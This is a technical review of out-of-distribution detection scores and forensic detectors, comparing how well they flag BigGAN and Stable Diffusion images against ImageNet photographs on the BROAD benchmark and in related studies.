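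ASH's results with the ViT match those of energy almost exactly on every test set in BROAD, so ASH apparently made no meaningful difference. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that ASH did much worse than energy on new classes with another ViT. Energy had an average AUROC of 72.4%, while the three versions of ASH had between 22% and 53%. They attribute such failures to negative features, which a ViT's last layer allows and a ResNet's doesn't. If positive and negative features cancel, the ratio $r$ can become small or even negative, and ASH-S no longer amplifies the features as intended. We can therefore learn little from BROAD's ViT results about how ASH treats generated images.

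### Why GradNorm flags BigGAN

Guille-Escuret and colleagues don't explain why GradNorm reaches 75.7% on BigGAN when most other scores fall below 50%, but its formula suggests a reason. The ResNet-50 tends to be more confident about BigGAN's images than about photographs, which should make $D$ large. If the product $U \cdot D$ is still small, the features must be small.

This is an inference from the formula and the table, and the BROAD paper doesn't test it. Its strength depends on how much $D$ varies. With 1,000 classes, $D$ is 1.998 for a certain prediction and 1.996 for an even split between two classes. If the top probability is 90%, $D$ is at least 1.798, only 10% below the maximum. $D$ falls much further only when a large share of the probability is spread thinly over many classes. Among images that the classifier labels confidently, GradNorm therefore depends almost entirely on feature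 size.

GradNorm ranks the BigGAN image as less familiar in 75.7% of pairs, and MSP ranks it as more familiar in 58.6%. Both must be true in at least 34% of pairs, since 75.7 + 58.6 − 100 = 34.3. If MSP is a fair stand-in for $D$, the BigGAN image has the smaller features in all of those pairs. Either image could have the smaller features in the remaining pairs, so the table can't show how many of the images have small features.

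The length of the logit vector offers some independent support. As an OOD score, it has an AUROC of 59.7% on BigGAN with the ResNet-50. The paper doesn't state whether short or long vectors count as unfamiliar, but its results on BROAD's adversarial images suggest short ones. On one set of attacks aimed at this ResNet-50, the maximum logit score has an AUROC of 18.5%, which means the top logits are unusually large, and the length score is similarly low at 13.5%. If short vectors do count as unfamiliar, BigGAN's images tend to have shorter logit vectors than photographs even though their top logits tend to be higher. That would fit an image with clear evidence for one class and little else. The ReAct result also fits, because ReAct's cap removes less from small features.

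To test this explanation directly, one could record $U$ and $D$ for every image and compute a separate AUROC for each, counting small values as unfamiliar. If the explanation is right, $U$ alone should score well above 50% on BigGAN and $D$ below 50%. A result near 50% for $U$ would refute it. Huang and colleagues made this measurement for four sets of new classes with a ResNetv2-101, a relative of the ResNet-50. $U$ alone averaged 74.7%, $D$ alone 81.7%, and their product 86.3%. Both factors therefore tended to be smaller for the new classes than for familiar images, whereas for BigGAN images $U$ is probably smaller and $D$ larger.

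Even if BigGAN's images have small features, the cause could be their plain composition, smooth textures or something else. Measuring $U$ on real photographs with one object and a plain background would help to distinguish these causes. If those photographs also had small features, GradNorm would be detecting a lack of clutter, and it would flag uncluttered photographs too.

The ResNet-50 is less confident about Stable Diffusion images than about photographs, which should help GradNorm flag them, but GradNorm's AUROC is only 55.5%. The features of these images are therefore probably no smaller than those of photographs and may be larger. With this classifier, switching from MSP to GradNorm raises AUROC by 34 points on BigGAN images but lowers it by 14 on Stable Diffusion images.

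With the ViT, GradNorm exceeds 70% on both generators and 90% on new classes, the most even performance in the table. But $U$ has a different meaning here, because a standard ViT normalises its features before the last layer, which largely fixes their overall length. The L1 size then mostly reflects whether activity is spread over many features or concentrated in a few, so a low value doesn't mean that the features are weak overall.

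### A detector that catches only BigGAN

DICE with the ViT has the highest AUROC on BigGAN of any score in BROAD, 86.3%. On new classes its AUROC drops to 55.7%, compared with 95.5% for energy. Removing weights destroys most of the information that separates known classes from new ones, and the information that remains happens to separate BigGAN's images from photographs.

The practical effect is easier to see at a fixed threshold. If all the sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of photographs, the AUROCs would correspond roughly to these detection rates for the ViT.

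| Score | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 2 | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7% | 27% | 77% |
| DICE | 46% | 18% | 7% |

DICE alone would miss almost every new class, so it can't replace energy. It could be a second detector alongside energy for someone who uses this particular ViT and expects BigGAN images, though it would still miss about half of those images.

DICE also doesn't distinguish generated images from altered photographs. Its AUROC is 82.1% on photographs with extreme brightness, nearly as high as on BigGAN, although the ViT still classifies most of those photographs correctly. On ordinary COCO photographs of single known objects, its AUROC is 57.4%, so DICE responds to more than a change of source.

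An operator would also have no reason to pick DICE from the 17 scores without testing it on BigGAN images. DICE is close to chance on BigGAN with the ResNet-50, and worse than energy on Stable Diffusion with the ViT. Anyone who has BigGAN images for such a test could train a detector on them directly.

DICE's poor result on new classes in BROAD may not carry over to other networks. With the ViT that Guglielmo and Masana tested, DICE had an average AUROC of 75.5% on new classes, slightly above energy's 72.4%. The poor result must therefore depend on the network, the test sets or DICE's settings.

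### The same scores on altered photographs

Energy and ReAct scores can shift with a change in appearance that barely affects the classifier's confidence. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD test set, zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the picture as more familiar than 95.3% of photographs of new classes. For energy, that share fell from over 99% to 83.7%, and for ReAct it fell to 61.4%. This sensitivity to appearance may be why energy flags Stable Diffusion's images somewhat better than MSP does.

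They also ran the scores on networks with random weights. Blurred photographs still tended to score as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Simple image statistics can therefore produce an AUROC far from 50% even when the network has learned nothing about what is normal. Running BROAD's generated images through an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much of each result comes from such statistics.

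Two studies from 2026 tested how well the scores find new classes when photographs of known classes are altered. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to both known and new classes. They used a RegNet, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana added altered photographs to the in-distribution set but left the new classes unaltered, which is called full-spectrum detection. The table gives average AUROCs.

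| Score | Lee and colleagues: unaltered | Lee and colleagues: all corrupted | Guglielmo and Masana: full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% | 67.7% |
| Maximum logit | 86.4% | 75.7% | 67.3% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| ReAct | 70.7% | 64.0% | 73.6% |
| ASH | 85.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| DICE | – | – | 71.4% |
| GradNorm | 57.3% | 77.4% | 75.2% |

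In the full-spectrum test, flagging an altered photograph of a known class counts as a false alarm. Energy falls from 84.0% in Guglielmo and Masana's ordinary test with a ResNet-50 to 66.7% in the full-spectrum test. If correctly labelled Stable Diffusion images also counted as in-distribution, energy's AUROC of 73.1% on the Stable Diffusion set would partly measure false alarms.

GradNorm's results vary the most between studies. With the RegNet, it was barely better than chance on unaltered images but did better than energy on corrupted ones. Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.3% on unaltered images with their ResNetv2-101, and found that widening a network of the same depth lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 84.6% to 78.9%. Even with a ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues got only 43% to 67% on mixtures of new classes. The success on BigGAN may therefore be specific to the two classifiers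 in BROAD.

ReAct is similarly unreliable. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports the effect of capping features, as ReAct does, before computing nine other scores. On average, capping made all nine scores worse on both networks tested, as measured by AUGRC, an error measure for which lower values are better. GradNorm worsened the most. ASH-S made little difference. In Guglielmo and Masana's ordinary test, by contrast, ReAct raised energy's AUROC with the ResNet-50 from 84.0% to 87.2%.

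## Detection from the classifier's internal features and from combined scores

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits. Its features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit, and a detector that uses only the logits misses all of these changes. Other detectors use the features directly, from the last layer or from earlier in the network. In BROAD, one of these has the best results on Stable Diffusion's images with both classifiers. But with the ResNet-50, most of these detectors rate BigGAN's images as more normal than photographs.

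The table gives the AUROCs that Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured for the methods explained below.

| Score | ResNet-50: BigGAN | ResNet-50: Stable Diffusion 2 | ResNet-50: new classes | ViT: BigGAN | ViT: Stable Diffusion 2 | ViT: new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, first block | 38.3% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 49.0% | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 39.0% | 71.9% | 72.3% | 53.6% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
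| Mahalanobis, all layers | 40.7% | 81.1% | 72.7% | 54.1% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| ViM | 32.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% | 46.9% | 75.2% | 95.8% |
| SHE | 63.7% | 64.0% | 76.7% | 57.3% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| CADet | 63.2% | 48.1% | 66.8% | 68.7% | 50.9% | 20.9% |

### Distance to the class averages

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. It first computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the smallest squared distance to any class:

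$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to its usual size. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class, an image that differs from the class mean by 2 in both has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 + (2/0.5)^2 = 17$. The feature that varies less contributes 16 of that 17.

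The method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which computes a separate distance in every layer. It also shifts the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class and trains a small model to weight the layers. Training that model requires examples of OOD images, so Guille-Escuret and colleagues used three versions of the method with fixed weights instead. One uses the output of the first block of layers, another uses the last layer, and the third averages the distances from all layers with equal weights. They probably also left out the pixel shift, because their computation takes only 1.2 times as long as plain classification, while ODIN, which needs such a shift, takes about three times as long.

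### Why all layers help on Stable Diffusion images

With both classifiers, the all-layer version has the highest AUROC of the 17 scores in BROAD on Stable Diffusion's images, at 81.1% and 90.8%. Misclassification can't explain values this high. With either classifier, a misclassified photograph has a larger all-layer distance than a correctly classified one in only 55% of pairs, so photographs misclassified as often as the Stable Diffusion images would have an AUROC of about 51%.

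The advantage probably arises because different layers respond to different departures from ImageNet. Early layers respond mostly to colour and fine texture, and late layers to objects. In the ResNet-50, the first block and last layer have AUROCs of 74.1% and 71.9%. If their scores were independent and followed bell curves, the best combination would reach about 81%, which matches the measured value. For the ViT, the same calculation gives only 85%, so the layers in between probably contribute as well. The BROAD paper doesn't report those layers separately, so this is an inference.

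The all-layer distance also flags altered photographs. With the ViT, its AUROC is 86.3% on photographs with extreme brightness and above 99% on blurred or noisy ones. On ordinary COCO photographs of single objects it is 46.7%, so a change of source alone has little effect. It drops to 26.1% on COCO photographs that show several ImageNet objects, which means the detector tends to rate crowded scenes as more normal than in-distribution images. Part of its success on Stable Diffusion images may therefore come from their tidy compositions.

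Adding the earlier layers works best for detecting generated images, but it lowers the ViT's AUROC on new classes from 97.4% to 89.2%. An operator who wants to find unknown objects would therefore choose a different version.

Combining layers can't help much with BigGAN's images because no reported layer separates them well in the intended direction. With the ResNet-50, even the first block gives an AUROC of only 38.3%, so the images' low-level features are evidently closer to the class averages than those of new photographs. This is consistent with a generator that learned from the same photographs and may have been truncated towards typical pictures.

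### Features outside the main subspace

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds information that the logits lack to the energy score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that training features vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. They first shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need the offsets $b_k$, which turns $h$ into $h'$. They then find the directions along which the training features are largest, which together form the principal subspace. The residual is the part of an image's features that lies outside it:

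$$r(x) = \lVert R^\top h' \rVert$$

The columns of $R$ are the remaining directions. An image with a large residual activates a combination of features that is rare among the training photographs.

ViM treats the residual as the logit of an additional class, "unfamiliar", and uses the softmax probability of that class as the OOD score:

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

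The constant $\alpha$ scales the residual so that, over the training images, this virtual logit is on average as large as the top real logit. Because only the ranking of images matters for the AUROC, we can replace the formula with a simpler one that gives the same order:

$$\alpha\, r(x) + s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

If $\alpha$ is 5, for instance, a photograph with a residual of 2 and an energy of −11 scores 10 − 11 = −1. A generated image with a residual of 1.6 and an energy of −11.5 scores 8 − 11.5 = −3.5 and looks more familiar than the photograph by both measures.

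This appears to happen with BigGAN. With the ResNet-50, energy alone has an AUROC of 42.4% on BigGAN's images, and adding the residual, as ViM does, lowers it to 32.5%, the worst result of any score. In at least 9.9% of pairs, energy ranks the BigGAN image as less familiar and ViM reverses the order, which can only happen if the BigGAN image has the smaller residual. The share of pairs in which it has the smaller residual is probably much larger, because a residual unrelated to the image's origin would act as noise and pull the AUROC towards 50%, but the AUROC fell further below it.

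BigGAN's images probably contain mostly combinations of features that are common in ImageNet and few of the oddities found in real photographs. The ViT shows the same pattern, with a drop from 54.8% for energy to 46.9% for ViM. Guille-Escuret and colleagues don't report results for the residual alone, which would show whether this explanation is right.

The same residual is very useful for detecting the difficult new classes in ImageNet-O, where it raises the ResNet-50's AUROC from 41.8% for energy to 68.5%. Those photographs also get confident predictions, but their features depart from the usual combinations. On Stable Diffusion's images, the residual changes the AUROC by no more than two points with either classifier, so it adds little to the information in the logits.

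### Stored class patterns

SHE, or simplified Hopfield energy, compares an image with a single stored pattern for the class that the classifier predicts. This approach comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2023), and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she* gives a compact implementation. The pattern $S_k$ is the mean feature vector of the training images that the classifier correctly assigned to class $k$. With $\hat y$ as the predicted class, the score is

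$$s_{\text{SHE}}(x) = -\,h \cdot S_{\hat y}$$

This resembles the negative of the top logit, $w_{\hat y} \cdot h + b_{\hat y}$, but the logit's weights $w_k$ can be negative, so features that suggest another class can lower it. The entries of $S_k$ are never negative, because a ResNet-50's features never are, so additional features can only make an image look more familiar.

In the earlier goldfish example, the clean generated image had features of 5, 0, 0, 0 for orange scales, fur, round rims and plants, and the cluttered photograph had 4, 3, 2, 3. If the stored goldfish pattern is 4, 0.5, 1, 2, its inner product is 20 with the generated image's features and 25.5 with the photograph's. The photograph therefore gets the higher SHE score, meaning it counts as more familiar, although the generated image has the higher goldfish logit.

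With the ResNet-50, SHE has nearly the same AUROC on BigGAN (63.7%) as on Stable Diffusion (64.0%). It is one of four scores above 50% on both, and of those above 60%, it has the smallest difference between the two. Detection is still weak on both generators. If SHE's scores for photographs and generated images were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs would detect only about 13% of either generator's images.

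### Agreement between altered copies

CADet makes several randomly altered copies of an image and measures how similar their features are. With $n$ copies and features $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the score is the negative of the average cosine similarity between them:

$$s_{\text{CADet}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

*CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained without class labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. The network should do this best on the kind of image it was trained on, so less similar features suggest an unfamiliar image. The full score also measures how similar the copies are to 300 stored photographs, and it uses 50 copies of each image.

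BROAD keeps only the agreement between copies, reduces the number of copies to five, and applies the method to ordinary classifiers. This leaves out the part of the method that mattered most for new classes. In the original experiments, the average agreement was 0.972 for ImageNet and 0.967 for photographs of new plant species, a difference of only half a standard deviation. For images with small adversarial changes, it was 0.954, about two standard deviations below ImageNet. BROAD's weak results on new classes, especially the ViT's 20.9%, therefore don't show how well the full method detects them.

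On BigGAN's images, CADet does better than most scores, with AUROCs of 63.2% for the ResNet-50 and 68.7% for the ViT, so altering a BigGAN image tends to change its features more than altering a photograph does. On Stable Diffusion's images, CADet is close to chance, and neither paper explains the difference. If the BROAD copies are mainly crops, as in the original method, BigGAN's objects may depend more on the whole picture being visible, but no published experiment tests this.

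### The length of the feature vector

BigGAN's images may have unusually small features, which could explain many of these results for the ResNet-50. GradNorm's success also suggests this. Small features lower the product in SHE, making an image look unfamiliar, but they also shrink the residual in ViM, making it look familiar. They might also explain CADet's result, because a change of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. For example, a perpendicular change of length 1 reduces the cosine similarity to 0.981 for a vector of length 5, but only to 0.995 for one of length 10.

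The Mahalanobis distance also depends on the length of the feature vector. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks, images with short feature vectors tend to get small distances whether or not they come from the training distribution. Lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. Black or single-colour images were often mistaken for in-distribution images because they activate the network so little.

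Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of photographs, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It improved 41 of the classifiers, some of them greatly, such as a SwinV2 transformer whose rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. A ResNet-50 was one of the three that did not improve, and its rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

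Müller and Hein didn't test images from GANs or diffusion models. Running their method on BigGAN's images could help explain the low distances even if it didn't improve detection. If normalising the features raised the AUROC from 39.0% to about 50%, small feature norms would be the likely cause. If the AUROC stayed near 39%, the features would be typical in direction too, and their closeness to the class averages would have to explain the low distances.

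### A mixture model of several scores

Since the scores have different weaknesses, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. They collected an image's scores in a vector $v$ and modelled how these vectors are distributed for real photographs. The model is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(v;\, m_i, C_i), \qquad s_{\text{mix}}(x) = -\ln p(v)$$

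Cluster $i$ has a weight $\pi_i$, a centre $m_i$ and a covariance matrix $C_i$. An image is suspicious if its combination of scores is unlikely, even when each score is ordinary by itself.

For example, take two scores with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 on photographs. About a third of photographs are at least one standard deviation from the mean on either score. An image with scores of 1 and 1 follows the usual pattern, while one with scores of 1 and −1 breaks it. For a single cluster, the squared Mahalanobis distances are

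$$\frac{1 - 1.6 + 1}{1 - 0.64} = 1.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + 1.6 + 1}{1 - 0.64} = 10$$

The second combination is about 85 times less likely than the first, and fewer than 1% of photographs are as unusual. Applying a threshold to each score separately would miss this combination.

To choose the scores, Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured how they vary together on held-out ImageNet photographs. They avoided taking several highly correlated scores, and among similar ones they preferred those that best detected the classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Weakly correlated scores provide more separate information, but they have fewer regular patterns for an unusual image to break, so this rule conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the model. If the two scores in the example were uncorrelated, the combinations (1, 1) and (1, −1) would be equally likely.

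The result was three sets:

| Set | Scores | Cost, ViT | Cost, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT set | GradNorm, ODIN, Mahalanobis (all layers and last layer), CADet, DICE, MSP, maximum logit | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| ResNet set | GradNorm, ODIN, Mahalanobis (all layers and last layer), CADet, ReAct, ViM, DOCTOR | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Fast set | MSP, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis (all layers and last layer) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

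Running times are given as multiples of the time for plain classification. CADet alone takes about five times as long because it processes five copies, and ODIN and GradNorm need gradients. None of the sets includes SHE.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues left misclassified photographs out of the fit because these often have unusual scores despite being in-distribution. They tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 clusters and chose 10, which worked best for detecting misclassified ordinary photographs. This choice required no OOD images. The number of clusters made little difference with the ResNet-50, where the average AUROC over all types of OOD image ranged only from 71.4% to 73.5%.

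### What the mixture gains and misses

The combined scores do well on both generators with the ViT, but only on Stable Diffusion with the ResNet-50.

| Set | ResNet-50: BigGAN | ResNet-50: Stable Diffusion 2 | ViT: BigGAN | ViT: Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT set | 46.2% | 74.9% | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet set | 47.7% | 77.0% | 68.4% | 84.7% |
| Fast set | 41.8% | 78.0% | 64.4% | 85.7% |

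With the ViT, the best single scores are still DICE on BigGAN and the all-layer Mahalanobis distance on Stable Diffusion. Each beats the mixture on that generator, but the mixture doesn't fail badly on either. If all scores followed normal distributions and the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, the mixture would catch about 20% of BigGAN's images and 44% of Stable Diffusion's, while the all-layer distance would catch about 7% and 59%.

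The fast set gives the clearest sign that unusual combinations of scores matter. With the ViT, its five scores have AUROCs of 53.6% to 54.9% on BigGAN's images, but together they reach 64.4%. Adding up evidence can't easily produce this gain, because five normally distributed scores of this strength would reach only about 60% together even if they were independent, and MSP, maximum logit and energy overlap heavily. The mixture probably benefits from flagging images whose scores disagree in unusual ways or are extreme in either direction.

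It is less clear why this fails with the ResNet-50. BigGAN's images tend to have confident predictions and short distances to the class averages, as do many of the correctly labelled photographs used to fit the mixture, so the images probably fall where the mixture places photographs. High confidence combined with a GradNorm score that indicates an unfamiliar input should be a warning sign. The ResNet set could detect this combination, but its AUROC of 47.7% suggests that enough real photographs share it to make it unreliable.

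Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that the mixture improves the average over BROAD's five types of OOD image by 6.9 percentage points with the ViT and 4.0 with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gain is measured against ReAct, which averages 69.8%. SHE averages 71.9% in the same table, so the mixture beats the best single score by only 1.9 points, and it takes almost eleven times as much computation as plain classification.

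### Newer work on internal features

Recent studies disagree about the value of intermediate layers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that certain hidden layers detect OOD images better than the final one, and combines energy scores from several layers. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that most networks do best near the final layer. Averaging confidence scores from several layers clearly helped some networks trained on images and captions, but hardly changed the results for ViTs trained on class labels.

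Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested photographs of plants, scenes and textures, not generated images. Their result agrees with BROAD's for new classes, where the ViT's last layer beats the all-layer average. It doesn't contradict the gain on Stable Diffusion's images, which differ from ImageNet more in appearance than in the objects they are meant to show.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on generated images in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They made the images with SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, by combining class names from the full ImageNet collection with a range of styles. They sorted the images by how much their content and style differed from the 1,000 standard classes, then ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50, including Mahalanobis and a method based on the nearest training images.

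When the content was close to the known classes, most detectors flagged the generated images more readily than real ones. Strong styles such as papercut also made images easier to detect. Long and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond to a difference between generated and real images even when content and style are the same. Their comparison can't establish this, because they measured how far real images departed from the known classes using the images themselves, but used the prompts for generated images. A generated image may depart further from the known classes than its prompt does.

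Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) offer evidence in *Beyond Perceptual Distance* that diffusion alone doesn't make an image's features unusual. They added noise to photographs and restored them with a diffusion model trained on in-distribution images. The classifier's features for restored ImageNet photographs stayed close to those of the originals, while its features for restored photographs of plant species outside ImageNet moved towards those of ImageNet images.

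Their detector scores an image by this movement, which it measures with the Mahalanobis distance between the features of the original and restored versions and the ratio of their energies. An image generated by the same diffusion model would probably move very little, so the detector would likely accept it as in-distribution.

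## Detectors that look for traces of generation

The detectors described so far reuse a classifier trained to recognize objects. Forensic detectors instead try to tell whether a picture came from a camera or a generator, by looking for traces that the generating process leaves in the pixels, whatever the picture shows. One forensic score separates BigGAN's images well from photographs but ranks Stable Diffusion's images as more natural than photographs. Most of BROAD's scores showed the reverse pattern with the ResNet-50.

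### Repeating patterns from upsampling

BigGAN's generator repeatedly doubles its grid by copying values into neighbouring positions. A row of 5, 7 and 4 becomes 5, 5, 7, 7, 4, 4, so every other difference between neighbours is zero (0, 2, 0, −3, 0). The filters that follow weaken this pattern but do not fully remove it, and each further doubling adds a pattern of its own.

The patterns are too faint to see in the finished picture, so Bi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Generated Images by Real Images Only*, first removed the picture itself. They passed each image $I$ through a denoising network $\Psi$ and kept what the network had taken out, the noise residual:

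$$R = I - \Psi(I)$$

They then computed the residual's Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly the residual repeats at each spatial frequency. The spectra of GAN images had regular peaks that those of photographs lacked. In a 256-pixel image, BigGAN's peaks lie 64 steps apart, so the pattern repeats every four pixels. StyleGAN, which enlarges its grids by a smoother interpolation, has peaks 32 steps apart, so its pattern repeats every eight pixels.

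### The decoder's fingerprint

Stable Diffusion also enlarges a small latent grid, but does so in a separate decoder after denoising. The finished image has 48 times as many numbers as the grid, so the decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. Most photographs contain detail that the decoder cannot reproduce, and some of it disappears when a photograph is compressed into the grid and decoded again. An image that the decoder generated should lose less detail in this process.

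Decoded images may also be too smooth at the smallest scale because they lack camera sensor noise. Zhou and Wang (2026) offer this as a likely explanation for some of their results in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, though they did not test it directly.

### Why an object classifier may miss the traces

Standard preprocessing for a ResNet-50 halves the width and height of a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image. A pattern that repeated every eight pixels then repeats every four, and one that repeated every two pixels disappears. A 256-pixel BigGAN image needs no resizing, so traces of generation can reach the first layer intact. If the ResNet-50 does not detect them, the cause must be in the network.

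Pooling is at most part of that cause. The ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 final grids, which discards the position of a detail but would preserve a pattern that covers the whole picture if some filter responded to it. Training does little to produce such a filter, because the training images are photographs and a generator's trace can't help predict their labels. Training programs also usually crop and rescale the photographs at random, which makes any pattern with an exact pixel spacing unreliable. The architecture can detect generator traces, since a ResNet-50 trained to tell generators apart can do so almost perfectly.

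He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, found some direct evidence that a network's training affects how it responds to generated images. When they added slight noise to real and generated images, DINOv2's features changed more for the generated images than for the photographs. The effect was much less obvious in a ResNet-50 and in CLIP. They suggest that training with class labels or captions directs a network towards the main object, whereas DINOv2, which learned from images alone, represents more of the whole picture.

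### Compression and file formats

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. The rounding can erase weak traces of generation, and the block borders can produce similar ones. In a 256-pixel image, a pattern that repeats every eight pixels produces peaks 32 steps apart in the frequency spectrum, so every second peak falls exactly where BigGAN's would. Bi and colleagues' detector samples the spectrum at multiples of 32 steps, which makes it especially sensitive to these JPEG peaks. They report that its performance declines under strong compression because the blocks leave peaks similar to those it looks for.

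Differences in file format can mislead both detectors and the researchers who study them. Many forensic studies use *GenImage* (2023), a collection of more than a million generated images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with ImageNet photographs for comparison. Its eight generators include BigGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. The photographs are JPEGs, while the generated images are PNG files, which lose no detail. A detector that simply labeled every JPEG as real and every PNG as generated would classify the whole collection correctly, but it would also label any generated image saved as a JPEG as real.

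*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from differences in compression and image size between the real and generated images. Removing both differences raised performance on unseen generators by more than 11 percentage points for both a ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small transformer. With the differences present, the detectors had an easy way to separate the two classes without learning traces that carry over to other generators.

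Researchers can avoid the problem by matching the compression of generated images and photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a version of GenImage in which both have about the same JPEG quality, along with Synthbuster, a test set of uncompressed images. Zhou and Wang re-saved all their images as JPEGs of quality 95. This changed their detectors' overall AUROC by only about one point, but it halved the apparent benefit of heavy compression for one detector. Before the correction, heavy compression raised that detector's AUROC from 74.0% to 76.2%. The smaller rise afterwards came almost entirely from BigGAN's images.

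### Training on one generator

The most direct forensic method is to train a classifier to distinguish real images from generated ones. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues did this in a paper first posted in 2019, and their detector became known as CNNSpot. They trained a ResNet-50 on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, an early GAN, and applied blur and JPEG compression during training to make the detector more robust. The detector also recognised images from GANs that were not used in training, which was a surprise at the time.

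CNNSpot's accuracy did not carry over to diffusion models. In a later comparison by Bi and colleagues, which used 500 photographs and 500 generated images per generator, it classified 76% of images correctly in the BigGAN test and 51% in the Stable Diffusion test, where guessing would give 50%.

Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images have the opposite weakness. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan et al., 2026) tested nine detectors trained on ImageNet photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the accuracy of six of them on GenImage. FreDect uses the frequency spectrum, AIDE combines the spectrum with image content, and UnivFD, RINE and Effort build on large pretrained encoders such as CLIP.

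| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | BigGAN | BigGAN, recalibrated with labels | BigGAN, recalibrated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.9% | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| FreDect | 99.5% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| UnivFD | 96.7% | 61.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| AIDE | 99.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| RINE | 99.9% | 86.2% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Effort | 99.8% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% |

The near-perfect results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are weak evidence of how well the detectors work on unseen generators, because that model is very similar to version 1.4. BigGAN is the harder test, and CNNSpot and FreDect do no better than chance on it.

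*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (Niu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) examines how this failure develops. Without any forensic training, CLIP's features place photographs close together and most generated images outside that cluster. Training CLIP's image encoder on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lets it separate that model's images cleanly, but its accuracy on other generators fluctuates and then declines as training continues. The encoder increasingly relies on details that only one generator produces.

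They address this by hiding the most textured patches of every training image, because these patches often contain the details specific to one generator. With 800 training images, the detector reached 99.0% on GenImage's BigGAN set and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same encoder with ordinary training reached 67.1% and 99.9%.

Such numbers are hard to compare across papers. For UnivFD on GenImage's BigGAN set, Yang and colleagues report 61.4%, Niu and colleagues cite 90.5%, and *Generated Images Are Easier to Forget* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 80.3%. A ten-point lead over another method's published figure may therefore reflect a different implementation rather than a better method.

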